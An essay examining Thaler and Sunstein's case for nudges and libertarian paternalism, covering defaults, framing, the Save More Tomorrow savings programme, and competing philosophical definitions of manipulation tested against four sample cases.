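Thaler and Sunstein were interested in people who must arrange other people's options, even though they may have nothing to sell. Their standard example is the director of a company cafeteria who notices that customers take more of whatever comes first in the line. Since something has to come first, she could order the food in the way she thinks will make customers best off, order it at random, try to make them as obese as possible, or try to give them what they would have chosen on their own. Thaler and Sunstein recommend the first option. They think the last, though it sounds more respectful, is often impossible because what customers choose depends on the order she picks.

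In their later vocabulary, the director is a choice architect and the layout of her counter is choice architecture. They argued their case to lawyers in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003), to economists in *Libertarian Paternalism* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2003), and to the general public in the book *Nudge* (2008). They knew that most readers would think "libertarian paternalism" was a contradiction. In their sense, a policy is paternalistic if it tries to influence people's choices in a way that will make them better off, and libertarian if they remain free to choose something else. A school that puts fruit before the desserts meets both conditions, since it hopes to improve the children's diet and still lets them choose dessert.

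On its page for *Nudge*, Random House credits the book with giving rise to more than 400 "nudge units" in governments around the world. Thaler and Sunstein rewrote it in 2021, adding material on "sludge", the friction that keeps people from getting what they want. According to Kirkus Reviews, they also accept in this edition that governments can combine nudges with taxes and even bans. Sunstein had earlier written, in a post quoted by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, that libertarian paternalists would disapprove of New York City's ban on trans fats in restaurants. The two positions are compatible if the bans they accept protect other people, as laws against drunk driving do, since the New York ban protected diners from their own choices.

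### What counts as a nudge

Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as any feature of choice architecture that predictably changes people's behaviour without forbidding an option or significantly changing their economic incentives. People must be able to avoid it with little effort or expense.

The cafeteria layout is a nudge because a customer who wants cake can still reach past the fruit, whereas a ban on cake would remove that choice. Sunstein (2018), in *Misconceptions about nudges*, also counts reminders, warnings, calorie labels and GPS devices that suggest a route the driver can ignore. None of these has to exploit a mistake. A text message about an appointment, for example, just reminds the patient, who can still choose not to go.

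Small taxes are harder to classify. Sunstein says flatly that a tax is not a nudge. But the definition excludes only significant changes in incentives, so a one-penny charge for a shopping bag might satisfy it. If shoppers respond much more strongly to that penny than they would to a penny added to the price of bread, the charge is probably working as a reminder and not as a price. Sunstein's rule is easier to apply, but it is hard to see why a trivial charge should disqualify a policy when a trivial amount of effort does not.

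Sunstein and Thaler are willing to make some choices take more effort. They discuss a cafeteria that keeps its desserts in a separate place, so diners have to get up again after the meal to get one. This takes slightly more time and trouble, but it helps diners who would eat a dessert if it were in front of them and would rather not. They accept the arrangement as long as the desserts are not hard to find. Sunstein has even mentioned speed bumps alongside road signs and public warnings when describing what nudges are for, although a driver who ignores a speed bump may have to pay for repairs.

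Sunstein and Thaler admit that there is no sharp line between libertarian and non-libertarian paternalism. A law requiring seat belts is not libertarian if the police enforce it with a large fine, but it comes closer to being libertarian as the expected fine falls towards zero. Some of the laws they cite in 2003 as libertarian paternalism would make poor examples of nudges. American employees can waive their right to sue over age discrimination, but only if the employer gives them at least 21 days to think about it and another seven to change their minds. Buyers from door-to-door salespeople have three days to cancel. Such cooling-off periods directly counter the methods Cialdini learned as a trainee, since they let a customer reconsider after the salesperson has left. Sunstein and Thaler think they make most sense for decisions that people make rarely and in a highly emotional state.

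The definition of a nudge doesn't require a good purpose. An advertiser who calls a toothpaste the best-selling brand is nudging shoppers, and so is an airline that ticks the insurance box in advance. A well-meant nudge doesn't have to be paternalistic either. A letter that gets people to pay their taxes benefits everyone else at least as much as it benefits them, and a rule that makes people organ donors unless they object benefits strangers. Sunstein and Thaler call steering people for the benefit of others "libertarian benevolence". It needs its own justification, because an argument for helping people with their own mistakes doesn't justify steering them for somebody else's sake.

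### The main tools

In *Nudging*, Sunstein (2014) lists the ten nudges he considers most important for policy. Most of them rely on a familiar tendency or correct one, as do the framing effects he and Thaler discuss elsewhere. Some also draw on Cialdini's principles.

| Tool | Example | Tendency | Cialdini's principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Employer enrols new staff in a pension unless they decline | Relies on inertia, and on people taking the default as advice | Social proof and authority, in part |
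| Framing | Surgeon gives the survival rate instead of the death rate | Relies on people accepting a description as it comes | None |
| Order and placement | Fruit comes before the desserts | Relies on people taking what is first or nearest | None |
| Social-norm message | Letter says that most people nearby pay their taxes on time | Relies on people following others | Social proof |
| Reminder | Text message says that a bill is due | Corrects forgetting and procrastination | None |
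| Simplification | College shortens its financial aid form | Corrects the tendency to give up on anything complicated | None |
| Commitment device | Smoker signs up now for a programme that starts on a set date | Relies on consistency to correct weak self-control | Commitment and consistency |
| Disclosure | Restaurant prints calories on the menu | Corrects ignorance | None |

Social-norm messages use Cialdini's principle of social proof. Sunstein ranks them among the most effective nudges, and his examples include telling hotel guests that nine out of ten guests reuse their towels. The German hotel experiments give some reason to doubt this ranking, at least for towel reuse.

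Commitment devices rely on the same wish to be consistent as the foot-in-the-door technique, but they are usually fairer to people. A smoker who enrols in a programme to stop smoking knows what she is committing herself to, while the Palo Alto residents who agreed to display a three-inch sign did not know that somebody would later ask them to display a huge one.

None of Sunstein's ten nudges relies on reciprocity, liking or scarcity, so his list largely avoids the problem that gifts posed for Cialdini's rule about honest cues. A government that sent taxpayers a small present with the bill would still be nudging them under the definition, but gifts aren't among the methods Sunstein recommends.

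Reminders, labels and simpler forms mostly inform people or remove obstacles. Sunstein regrets that *Nudge* did not say more about making it easier for people to get where they already want to go, which he calls navigability. But even accurate information is not always neutral, because someone chooses what to include. Nutrition labels list calories but not flavour, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they may lead people to choose food for their health instead of for its taste.

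Simplification can also mean offering fewer options. When Sweden partly privatised its state pension, it admitted every fund manager who met certain conditions, and ran a large publicity campaign urging people to choose their own investments from more than 450 funds instead of accepting the default. Few people took the default, and the most popular fund on offer, with about 5% of the market, invested mainly in internet shares. Sunstein and Thaler thought it too early to judge the results, but doubted that anyone needs 450 funds. A long list is more useful when people know what they like and can predict what each option will be like, as with ice cream, than when they cannot tell how a choice will affect their lives, as is true of most people choosing between investment funds.

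Defaults have attracted the most attention, and Sunstein thinks they may be the most effective nudges. He and Thaler saw one at the University of Chicago, where both taught. A change in tax law let employees pay for parking out of untaxed income, a useful saving when parking cost as much as $1,200 a year. The university switched everyone to the new arrangement unless they objected. Sunstein and Thaler suspect that if it had sent out a form instead, many professors, probably including themselves, would have left it buried in their offices and gone on paying more, although in theory every employee would have returned it.

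Inertia is the obvious reason people keep a default, but Sunstein and Thaler discuss others. People who are unsure what to do may take the default as a sign of what most people do or what informed people recommend. As evidence, Sunstein and Thaler cite the finding that automatic enrolment in pension plans most affected women and African Americans, and speculate that these groups may be less confident about choosing savings plans. This evidence is weak, because the same pattern would appear if these groups had been the least likely to enrol before and so had the most room to change.

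Another explanation is the endowment effect, people's tendency to value things more once they own them. In one study, law students imagined a job with two weeks' holiday guaranteed by law and said how much salary they would give up for two more. The median answer was $6,000. Other students imagined that the law gave them the extra two weeks unless they waived the right. They wanted $13,000 to give it up.

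People may also have no settled preference that a default could override. In a British study of road safety, researchers asked people how much they would pay to reduce their yearly risk of dying by 4 in 100,000. They started some people at £25 and others at £75, then moved the figure up or down. Those who started at £25 would pay at most £149, while those who started at £75 would pay at least £232. The researchers had hoped the starting figure would make little difference.

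Sunstein and Thaler say that which of these explanations is right does not greatly matter for their purposes, since defaults affect behaviour in any case, but it matters a good deal for comparing them with Cialdini's honest persuaders. If employees keep a default because they take it as advice, the default is a cue that can be true or false. At one company that introduced automatic enrolment, most new employees kept the default contribution of 3% of their pay, a rate that fewer than 1% of earlier employees had chosen. If they thought somebody had worked out that 3% was enough for a comfortable retirement, they were relying on expert advice that nobody had given. An employer can fix this by choosing a better rate or by saying plainly that 3% is only a start. Neither remedy would do much for employees who had never got round to changing the rate.

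### Save More Tomorrow

Thaler and the economist Shlomo Benartzi designed a savings programme, Save More Tomorrow, that uses several of these tools together. American employees with a 401(k), a workplace retirement account, choose how much of their pay to put into it. Many save little, and even those who intend to save more tend to put it off. Under the programme, employees agree in advance to raise their contributions each time they get a pay rise.

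The delay deals with present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate gains and losses. People find it easier to agree to save more from next year's pay than from this month's, because saving later doesn't reduce what they can spend now.

Timing contribution increases to match pay rises deals with loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. An employee who raises her contribution in an ordinary month sees her take-home pay fall. If the increase comes out of a pay rise, her take-home pay can stay the same or go up a little, and she experiences the extra saving as a smaller gain. This works partly because people think in dollars and give less thought to inflation, which makes the same pay buy less than it did a year earlier.

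The increases then continue at every pay rise until the employee reaches a maximum or leaves. The inertia that had kept her from saving now keeps her in the programme. She can leave at any time, which makes the design libertarian and probably makes joining easier.

Thaler and Benartzi (2004), in *Save more tomorrow*, describe the programme's first trial, at a medium-sized manufacturing company. A financial consultant hired by the company met 286 of the 315 eligible employees and recommended a savings rate to each. Only 79 took his advice straight away. He offered the other 207 Save More Tomorrow, which would raise their contributions by three percentage points at each pay rise, and 162 of them (78%) joined. Four pay rises later, 80% of those who had joined were still in it. Employees were not assigned to the programme at random.

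| Employees | Number | Saving before (% of pay) | After first pay rise | After second | After third | After fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined Save More Tomorrow | 162 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 9.4 | 11.6 | 13.6 |
| Took the consultant's advice | 79 | 4.4 | 9.1 | 8.9 | 8.7 | 8.8 |
| Declined both | 45 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Never met the consultant | 29 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 6.6 | 6.2 |

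Those who joined had been saving the least. By the second pay rise they were saving more than the people who had accepted the consultant's advice, and within 40 months they had the highest savings rate of any group. Savings rates hardly moved among employees who did neither, so a company-wide change, such as a sudden interest in retirement, is unlikely to explain the result.

The participants were still a self-selected group. All of them had agreed to see a consultant, heard that they were saving too little, and then chosen to do something about it. Some might eventually have raised their contributions anyway. The trial cannot show how less interested employees would respond, and a company that only posted a leaflet about the programme should not expect 78% of its staff to join. The trial also tested the whole package at once, so its success, like that of Cialdini's sales pitches, does not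 show which parts were effective. The meeting with the consultant may have been an important one. The figures also do not show whether employees funded their extra saving by borrowing more elsewhere.

Even so, the participants had just refused to save more, and it is hard to believe that most of the fourfold increase would have happened anyway. Thousands of employers now offer the programme, according to Random House.

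The original version is also one of the easiest nudges to defend, because people had to sign up for it after someone explained the plan to them. Inertia then helped them do what they had said they would do. Some employers have since made the increases automatic for anyone who does not object. That reaches people who would never have met the consultant, but without their explicit agreement, so the case for it depends much more on the general argument for libertarian paternalism.

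### The argument for libertarian paternalism

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People make predictable errors, choosing things that they would not choose with full information, unlimited ability to think and no lack of willpower.
2. Someone often has to arrange the options, and any arrangement will affect what people choose.
3. People who dislike the recommended option can avoid it at little cost.
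4. Therefore, choice architects should pick the arrangement that makes choosers better off, as judged by the choosers themselves.

The last phrase comes from the book, and critics have discussed it at length. In 2003, Thaler and Sunstein wanted "better off" to be measured "as objectively as possible".

To support their first premise, Thaler and Sunstein point out that nobody really believes people always choose what is best for themselves. A chess novice playing an expert will lose because he makes bad moves, which a few hints would improve. People choose better where they have experience and good information, so they need less help choosing an ice cream than choosing a medical treatment.

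Thaler and Sunstein's most useful evidence comes from a study by Benartzi and Thaler, who asked employees to bring in their latest retirement account statements. The employees then saw the range of retirement incomes they could expect from three unlabelled portfolios. One was their own, and the other two matched the average and median choices of their colleagues. Only 20% preferred their own portfolio to the median one. This is better evidence than an outsider's opinion that they had invested badly, because the employees judged for themselves.

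The evidence about diet is less convincing. In 2003 Sunstein and Thaler argued that Americans could not be choosing the best diets for themselves, since more than 60% were overweight or obese. But people may accept some risk to their health because they enjoy food, and outsiders may mistake a reasonable compromise between several goals for an error. Sunstein later called this kind of objection the best form of the complaint that nudgers think people are irrational. The portfolio study largely avoids the problem because employees compared portfolios on the one thing they presumably wanted from them.

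Even if people make mistakes, a choice architect would not necessarily make fewer. Sunstein and Thaler accept that planners are human, with biases of their own and interest groups pressing on them. Their answer relies on the third premise, since people can reject a bad default but not a bad ban. Sunstein therefore finds it odd that people who distrust government put so much effort into attacking nudges rather than mandates. He and Thaler similarly tell those who fear a slippery slope towards harsher rules that an easy way out makes the slope much less steep.

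The right to opt out protects only people who use it. A default works largely because many people never get round to changing it, and those are the people a bad default will harm. Allowing people to opt out is still much better than forbidding it, since it protects anyone with strong or unusual needs, such as an employee who urgently needs the money. But the more powerful the default, the less reassuring it is that people could have refused it.

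The same difficulty arises when planners choose a default. Sunstein and Thaler would ideally compare the full costs and benefits of each arrangement. When that is impractical, they suggest picking what most people would choose if they had to decide explicitly, making everyone decide, or picking the default that the fewest people reject. They acknowledge that the majority's choice, which the first rule relies on, may itself depend on the starting point. The last rule has a similar flaw, because a low rate of opting out may reflect inertia as easily as satisfaction. Sunstein and Thaler reply that workers who realised they had been "tricked" into saving too much might well make the effort to leave, so a low opt-out rate supports automatic enrolment without proving that it helps. Their reply is fair if workers check their payslips and notice how much they are saving.

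### Is influence unavoidable?

Sunstein and Thaler rely heavily on the second premise. They call their opponents' objection to all steering "a literal nonstarter", because no cafeteria, employer or government can avoid steering people. An employer, for example, has to decide what happens to employees who never return the pension form, and saving nothing is only one possible default.

Legislatures also have to choose a default. New Jersey gave drivers a cheaper insurance policy with a limited right to sue after an accident, and let them buy the full right for a higher premium. Pennsylvania included the full right and let drivers give it up for a lower premium. Most drivers in both states kept the default. About 20% of drivers in New Jersey bought the full right, while 75% in Pennsylvania kept it. Sunstein and Thaler see no reason to think that people in the two states wanted different things.

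One way to avoid setting a default is to make everybody choose. Sunstein and Thaler reply that this is also an arrangement with its own effects, and that many people would rather not decide. Both points are true, but opponents of nudging usually object to steering people towards a particular answer, and neither point shows that requiring a choice does this.

The cafeteria director could also choose at random, but Thaler and Sunstein dismiss this option because nobody would want her to leave her customers' health to chance if she could improve it. In other settings, choosing at random is clearly right. Candidates whose names come first on a ballot may gain votes, and some American states rotate the order so that no candidate gets the advantage in every district. An election official who put the best candidate first could truthfully say that somebody had to come first, but voters would rightly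 be outraged. The need for some order does not by itself justify using it to steer voters.

Part of the argument's appeal comes from a shift in the meaning of "paternalism". Thaler and Sunstein first define a policy as paternalistic if planners select it with the goal of making people better off by influencing their choices. Later they write that paternalism, "in the form of effects on individual choices, is often unavoidable". But planners can avoid having that goal even when they can't avoid affecting choices. A director who arranges her counter at random, or by whatever is easiest to restock, influences her customers without being paternalistic in the first sense.

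Thaler and Sunstein then urge readers to drop the "less interesting question" of whether to be paternalistic and ask which paternalistic option to choose. A critic in Cato Unbound, an online magazine, replied that this is itself a framing device. People tend to accept a question as it is put to them, and readers who accept this one have already conceded that planners should steer people's choices. The charge is a little unfair, since Thaler and Sunstein give their reasons openly and anyone can check them. But the critic is right that whether to be paternalistic is still an open question.

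The premise that steering is unavoidable also applies to only some nudges. Someone has to set a default, put the food in some order and describe an operation in some words, but nobody has to send a reminder, tell hotel guests that others reuse their towels, print a frightening picture on a cigarette packet or invent Save More Tomorrow. Sunstein concedes that some nudges, including public campaigns and warnings, are optional. He defends them on other grounds, such as the good they can do and the fact that companies will keep promoting cigarettes and unhealthy food whatever the government does. Those may be good reasons, but they have to justify optional nudges without that premise.

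Even where some influence is unavoidable, deliberate influence is not necessarily acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the story of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a subway train so crowded that he cannot avoid bumping into other passengers. One of them is a rival for the same job, and Jones deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes so that he will be late. Somebody was certain to bump into the rival anyway, but that does not excuse Jones.

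A defender of nudges could answer that Jones selfishly harms his rival, whereas the cafeteria director wants to help her customers. That difference is real, but relying on it concedes that a nudge needs more justification than the fact that some influence was unavoidable. If Jones had instead bumped a stranger away from a dangerous gap, people would judge him kindly because of his intention and how little he harmed the stranger. The crowding on the train would matter little in either case. The director likewise has to defend her layout by its purpose, its results and the way it influences people, not merely by saying that the food had to go somewhere.

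The premise still rules out the objection that the director should leave her customers uninfluenced, since she can't. If she knows that putting cake first will sell more cake, doing so out of habit is also a decision with foreseeable results, and she needs some reason for putting cake first rather than fruit. If two layouts work on customers in the same way and differ only in what they promote, it would be strange to insist on the less healthy one just because nobody chose it deliberately.

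The surgeon from the lung cancer problem is in a harder position. She has to describe the operation somehow, and even if she gives both the survival rate and the death rate, one must come first. But she can deliberately choose her words either to help her patient understand the risk or to get his agreement, and having to describe the operation is not a reason to prefer one aim over the other.

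## The case that nudges manipulate

Thaler and Sunstein defend nudges on the grounds that they take away no options. Their philosophical critics mostly accept this but do not think it answers the charge of manipulation. An employer can influence her staff by changing their options or by changing how they weigh them. If she interferes with how they weigh their options, keeping all the options available does little to excuse it.

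### Control over one's own judgement

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argued in 2010 that this kind of interference can be more intrusive than a law. They compare a driver who wears a seat belt only because the law requires it with an imaginary man who brushes his teeth because of a subliminal message. The driver's options are limited, but she can still weigh the fine against the discomfort and knows why she buckled up, while the man has not weighed anything. Collins, in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, quotes their conclusion that shaping people's choices for their own benefit is "alarmingly intrusive" to the extent that it lessens their control over their own evaluations. Gingerich (2015), in *The Political Morality of Nudges in Healthcare*, quotes a similar claim that attempts to undermine a person's control over her own deliberation are at first sight as threatening to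 liberty as open coercion.

Both statements are conditional. A subliminal message is an extreme case, and putting fruit before the desserts is far less extreme. Under this argument, leaving people's options open is not enough to clear a nudge of manipulation, but the argument counts against a particular nudge only if that nudge actually takes over someone's evaluation.

Wilkinson, who teaches politics at the University of Auckland, also thinks that manipulation is in one way worse than coercion. When a government taxes or punishes something, people can still decide for themselves how to respond, whereas a victim of manipulation has lost control of a belief, an action or both. So he thinks defenders of nudging cannot answer the charge of manipulation just by saying that nudging isn't coercive.

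He thinks only some nudges manipulate. A government that makes credit card companies state clearly what customers pay in fees and interest is only informing those customers. One that gives job-seekers a bogus psychometric test to boost their resilience is deceiving them, and deceit is the clearest form of manipulation. For less obvious cases, he looks at what the nudgers intend. An employer who enrols everyone in a pension but sincerely wants people to opt out if they have good reasons not to save is not trying to control anyone. Officials who say they will nudge first and regulate if that fails are clearly seeking a particular result, and they are manipulating people if their method is also manipulative.

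Under this test, if two employers send out identical pension forms, one hoping that the right people will opt out and the other hoping that nobody will, only the second could be a manipulator. That is odd if manipulation happens inside the employees' heads, but it makes sense if manipulation is a way of behaving towards them.

Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, looks instead at the person making the choice. He uses an old example in which people buying a new car often add an expensive radio, but would never spend that much on the same radio if the dealer offered it to them the next day. Once someone points this out, they try to be more consistent, some by turning down the radio at the dealer's and others by deciding that they might as well buy it the next day. Bovens infers that they had been acting on a rule they could not identify with.

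The same goes for the cafeteria, since nobody believes that a dish is better for coming first in the line. A diner who takes the carrots because they came first is responding to something he wouldn't count as a reason to eat them, and in that sense his action is not autonomous. This would be true even at home, if he had put the carrots at the front of his own fridge. He would have chosen the arrangement autonomously, but he would still be picking up the carrots because of their position.

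Bovens adds that such techniques "work best in the dark", since students might respond less if the cafeteria explained its layout. He supports this with examples, not experiments, but his point about reasons does not depend on it. A student could read a notice about the layout and still take the carrots because they came first.

Bovens worries less about a nudge that corrects forgetfulness or weak will, and so brings people's actions into line with their overall preferences, than about one that pushes them towards something they do not want on reflection. But even a welcome nudge can have drawbacks. Someone who eats well only where others have arranged the food may find it hard to say what she really prefers. People who are constantly nudged may also become less able to run their own lives, which Bovens calls infantilisation and admits would be hard to measure.

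### Rival definitions

These objections rely on a rough idea of manipulation as influence that takes over how someone decides. Philosophers who have tried to make the idea exact disagree widely, and it helps to test their proposals on the same four cases:

1. An employer enrols new staff in a pension unless they decline.
2. A surgeon tells a patient that "90% survive" an operation, and leaves out the death rate, because she wants him to consent.
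3. A tax office writes to people who have not paid that most of their neighbours have, which is true.
4. An online shop displays "only two left" when its warehouse is full.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts most definitions of manipulation into three rough groups, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. The first is the simplest. Subliminal advertising would be a perfect example if it worked as well as people imagine. But if "bypassing" means that deliberation plays no part at all, hardly anything counts as manipulation. Someone who gives in to a guilt trip has usually thought about it. The fraudulent shop's customer may think hard about whether to buy today, starting from a false premise. But an employee who never opens the pension letter joins without any deliberation. Under this strict definition, the pension is manipulative and the fraudulent shop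 is not, which is a good reason to reject the definition.

A looser definition counts every non-rational influence as manipulation. That includes guilt trips, but also graphic pictures of what smoking does and appeals to the Golden Rule that ask people to imagine being on the receiving end. Few would call the last two manipulative. One could exclude them by treating appropriate emotions as reasons, but would then have to say which emotions are appropriate, and that is close to the original question of which influences are manipulative.

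Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, which affects people in a way they are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Their example is a person who loves martinis but ought not to drink. If her friends parade the finest martinis in front of her, they are tempting her, but she can see what they are doing and allow for it. Other friends, knowing she worries about her weight, share articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them. She decides not to drink, and agrees that this is the better decision. Susser and colleagues say that only the friends who shared the articles manipulated her, because she thought the decision was her own when they had secretly planned it.

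The usual counterexamples to the claim that manipulation must be hidden are nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, whose targets normally know what is being done to them. The philosopher Moti Gorin gives a harder case, in which an employee openly tries to get a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to start drinking again so that he can beat her to a promotion. Susser and colleagues answer that if someone knows about an influence and cannot resist it, it is coercion, and if she can resist it but does not, she has acted on bad reasons. This is hard to believe. If the colleague gives in, the employee has deliberately targeted the weakest point in her judgement, and that does not become ordinary persuasion because she could see him doing it.

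Sunstein also objects that nobody can say exactly what must be disclosed. A government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets does not also explain the psychology that makes them effective. Susser and colleagues reply, more convincingly this time, that people get by on reliable assumptions. Anyone can guess that health officials put the pictures there to discourage smoking. If the alcohol industry had bribed the officials, hoping that smokers would switch to alcohol, the public would have good reason to feel manipulated. Bovens similarly holds that a nudge is acceptable only if a watchful person could spot it. Such a person could notice how food is arranged on a counter, but not a subliminal image.

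Trickery accounts define manipulation by what the manipulator tries to produce in the other person's mind. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions each have a standard. A belief should be true, for example, and an emotion should suit the situation. In his view, manipulating people means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these standards, as Iago does when he fills Othello with false beliefs and groundless suspicion. Anne Barnhill adds that falling short is typically or probably not in the victim's interest. Trickery accounts can explain why a guilt trip is sometimes manipulative even when everyone can see it, since the guilt is excessive.

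An account of manipulation that requires deception does not explain nagging, because a child who asks for an ice cream forty times has not deceived his parents. Social proof is also a problem for such an account. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, points out that the cult leader Jim Jones seems to have manipulated his followers by exploiting their tendency to follow the crowd, and that exploiting this tendency is not deceptive.

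If manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion, it is easy to explain why nagging counts as manipulation. Faden, Beauchamp and King apply this view to a doctor whose patient accepts a drug only to stay on good terms with her. But manipulation does not always involve pressure, since Iago can manipulate Othello without pressuring him. Most philosophers who write about manipulative pressure treat it as one form of manipulation among others. Defining manipulation as "trickery or pressure" would cover more cases, but would not explain why two such different things are both called manipulation.

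Noggle suggested in 2025 that trickery and pressure both work by inducing a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty belief or feeling, and pressure produces an akratic choice, one that goes against the person's own better judgement. A father who thinks ice cream before dinner is a bad idea, but buys one anyway to stop his son's whining, makes this second kind of mistake. The claim that manipulative pressure always works this way is doubtful. The father may correctly judge that ten minutes' peace is worth the price of an ice cream, and still feel that his son has manipulated him.

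Sunstein's definition of manipulation allows for degrees. As Susser and colleagues quote him, an influence is manipulative "to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. They see a problem with the word "sufficiently". Sunstein thinks it might be justified to manipulate a kidnapper to save the victim. But if it is justified, they argue, the influence engaged the kidnapper's reflection as much as it should have, so by Sunstein's definition it wasn't manipulation. Sunstein could avoid this problem by setting the required amount of engagement without regard to the stakes. Influencing the kidnapper this way would then still count as manipulation, even though it was justified. But Sunstein would still have to say how much engagement a patient or a cafeteria customer is owed, which is most of what the two sides disagree about.

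Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, defines manipulation as negligent influence. Manipulators want a result and do not choose their method because it might show the other person reasons, but they need not intend to mislead anybody. The definition covers a shop whose software tests hundreds of messages and keeps whichever sells the most, even if nobody at the company decided to deceive customers. It also seems to cover some harmless people, such as a job candidate who wears his best suit to an interview, usually without considering whether it gives the interviewer a reason to hire him.

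Massimo Renzo's account, also from 2025, is more demanding. He writes that manipulators intentionally interfere with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. A nudge that leads someone to the right choice can therefore still be manipulative. Like other accounts of this kind, Renzo's is hard to assess until somebody specifies which reasons count, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. They might depend on what would actually benefit her, what makes sense given her beliefs, or what morality requires.

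Shlomo Cohen, in a book published the same year, doubts that any set of conditions can define manipulation. He treats it as a cluster concept, a term that applies to things because they resemble the clear cases. The metaphor of operating a person like a machine connects these cases. It fits better when an influence works inside a person's mind, plays on psychological weaknesses, lacks transparency, has effects that the person does not want, or departs from what people expect in the situation. None of these features is necessary, most come in degrees, and no sharp line separates manipulation from other influence. This is probably the most accurate description of how people use the word, but it is less useful for writing rules, such as a hospital's rule for its surgeons.

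### How the definitions apply

The definitions that give something like a yes or no treat the four cases as follows:

| Manipulation as | Pension default | "90% survive" | True tax letter | False "only two left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Only if the employer obscures it | Yes | Only if its purpose is unclear | Yes |
| Trickery | Only if staff mistake it for advice | Only if the patient ends up underrating the risk | Probably not | Yes |
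| Pressure | No | No | If it works by shame | Perhaps, by hurrying people |
| Too little appeal to reflection | Depends how much is enough | Probably | Depends how much is enough | Probably |
| Carelessness about reasons | If the employer cares only about numbers | Yes | If the office cares only about revenue | Yes |
| Interference with reasons | Usually not | Yes | Not if neighbours' conduct is a reason to pay | Yes |

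The definitions largely agree about lies, but disagree about true statements and arrangements chosen for their effect. The shop hides the truth, creates a false belief and gives its customers a false reason to hurry. The definitions also explain what is wrong with a fraud that nobody discovers, which Cialdini's argument against counterfeit cues could not. According to most of them, the shop has wronged the buyer by how it got her to decide, even if she never finds out and goes on trusting such notices.

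The charge of manipulation applies almost as strongly to the surgeon, although she says nothing false. Her patient assumes that she is only informing him when she is trying to get his agreement, so the influence is hidden. She chose the survival rate because it works, which makes her careless in Klenk's sense. On Renzo's account, she acts wrongly even if the operation is the right choice, because the patient would be agreeing to it for the wrong reason. Wilkinson gives a similar example that relies on fear: telling people that something "doubles your risk of a stroke" when it raises the risk from 0.001% to 0.002%.

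On trickery accounts, it is less clear whether the surgeon manipulates her patient. Suppose he is so frightened that he greatly overestimates the danger. Hearing the survival rate may bring his fear closer to the facts, in which case she has corrected a faulty attitude instead of creating one. On Noggle's early version, what matters is whether she believed she was correcting his attitude, while on others it is whether she actually was. A surgeon who was sincere but mistaken would therefore be innocent on Noggle's version and guilty on the others.

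The definitions differ most over the tax letter. Susser and colleagues discuss a real campaign in which Minnesota told its citizens that 90% of them paid their taxes. They call it plausibly manipulative, depending on how the state conveyed the figure, because its purpose may have been hidden. A hidden purpose seems doubtful in a letter from a tax office to somebody who owes tax, since the recipient knows what the office wants. It is harder to say whether other people's payments are a reason to pay. They are for someone willing to contribute as long as others do their share, but someone who merely hates being the odd one out is responding to social pressure.

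Wilkinson noticed the same difference in his water bill in New Zealand, which shows how much water an average family of each size uses. Some households may cut down just to match the norm. When Wilkinson saw that his own use was above it, he looked for a leak and fixed it. The same message might therefore manipulate some households and give others useful evidence, so it is hard to classify without knowing who reads it.

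The pension default is the mildest of the four, at least when the employer explains it, because it involves no false claims or pressure. But an employer who knows that some staff mistake the default rate for expert advice, and relies on that mistake, is tricking them. On Klenk's stricter account, an employer also manipulates staff by choosing automatic enrolment only because it raises participation, without considering whether it shows them a reason to save.

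Most of these definitions are hard to apply to the employee who ignores the letter, because they describe ways of corrupting a decision and she has not made one. Bovens can still object that she is not saving for reasons of her own, but if the default had been not to enroll her, she would not have stayed out for reasons of her own either.

### Why it might be wrong to manipulate people for their own good

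Harm, the obvious objection to manipulation, cannot explain what is wrong with a nudge that helps. The patient might live ten years longer because of the surgeon's wording and still have a complaint about it.

The most common explanation is that manipulation undermines autonomy. *The ethics of nudging* (Schmidt and Engelen, 2020) distinguishes three things this autonomy can mean, apart from concerns about the danger of giving someone unchecked power: freedom of choice, which depends on the options a person has; acting on desires that are truly one's own; and rational agency, which concerns how well a person reasons about what to do.

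People can have freedom of choice, reason for themselves or get what they really want without having all three. A driver who obeys the seat belt law has lost some freedom of choice, but her reasoning is intact. If a cafeteria steers a man who is happy overeating towards the salad, he keeps all his options but does not get what he really wants. A dieter who takes the carrots because they came first has all her options and gets what she wants, but her reasoning had little to do with the choice.

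Libertarian paternalism aims to protect people's freedom of choice and respect their desires, but it has no comparable safeguard for their reasoning, the part of autonomy that most concerns Hausman and Welch. Saying that the dieter was free to take the cake and is glad she did not does not by itself answer their objection. Schmidt and Engelen quote the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who wishes that he "could be made a better chooser" instead of having someone take advantage of his thoughtlessness, even for his own benefit.

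Sarah Buss denies that autonomy has much to do with why manipulation is wrong. She argues that a manipulator does not take away people's ability to choose, and usually relies on their making a choice. She adds that an autonomous person would not reject all manipulation, because courtship normally involves a good deal of it. Her first argument succeeds only if autonomy means freedom of choice. A patient with a distorted idea of the risk still makes his own decision, but he is less able to get what he wants from it. Her second argument is stronger, though people who enjoy courtship have arguably accepted some artifice as part of it.

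A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more troublesome for the autonomy account. A woman has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner but is now tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into staying away. He has helped her keep to her own decision, and most people would say he did the right thing. Many would also say that an honest method would have been better if one was available, which suggests that his manipulation was wrong in some way even though it increased her autonomy overall. Supporters of the autonomy account can reply that he undermined her autonomy briefly to protect it for longer. That reply fits the dieter's case less well, because one helping of carrots does not secure the dieter any future independence.

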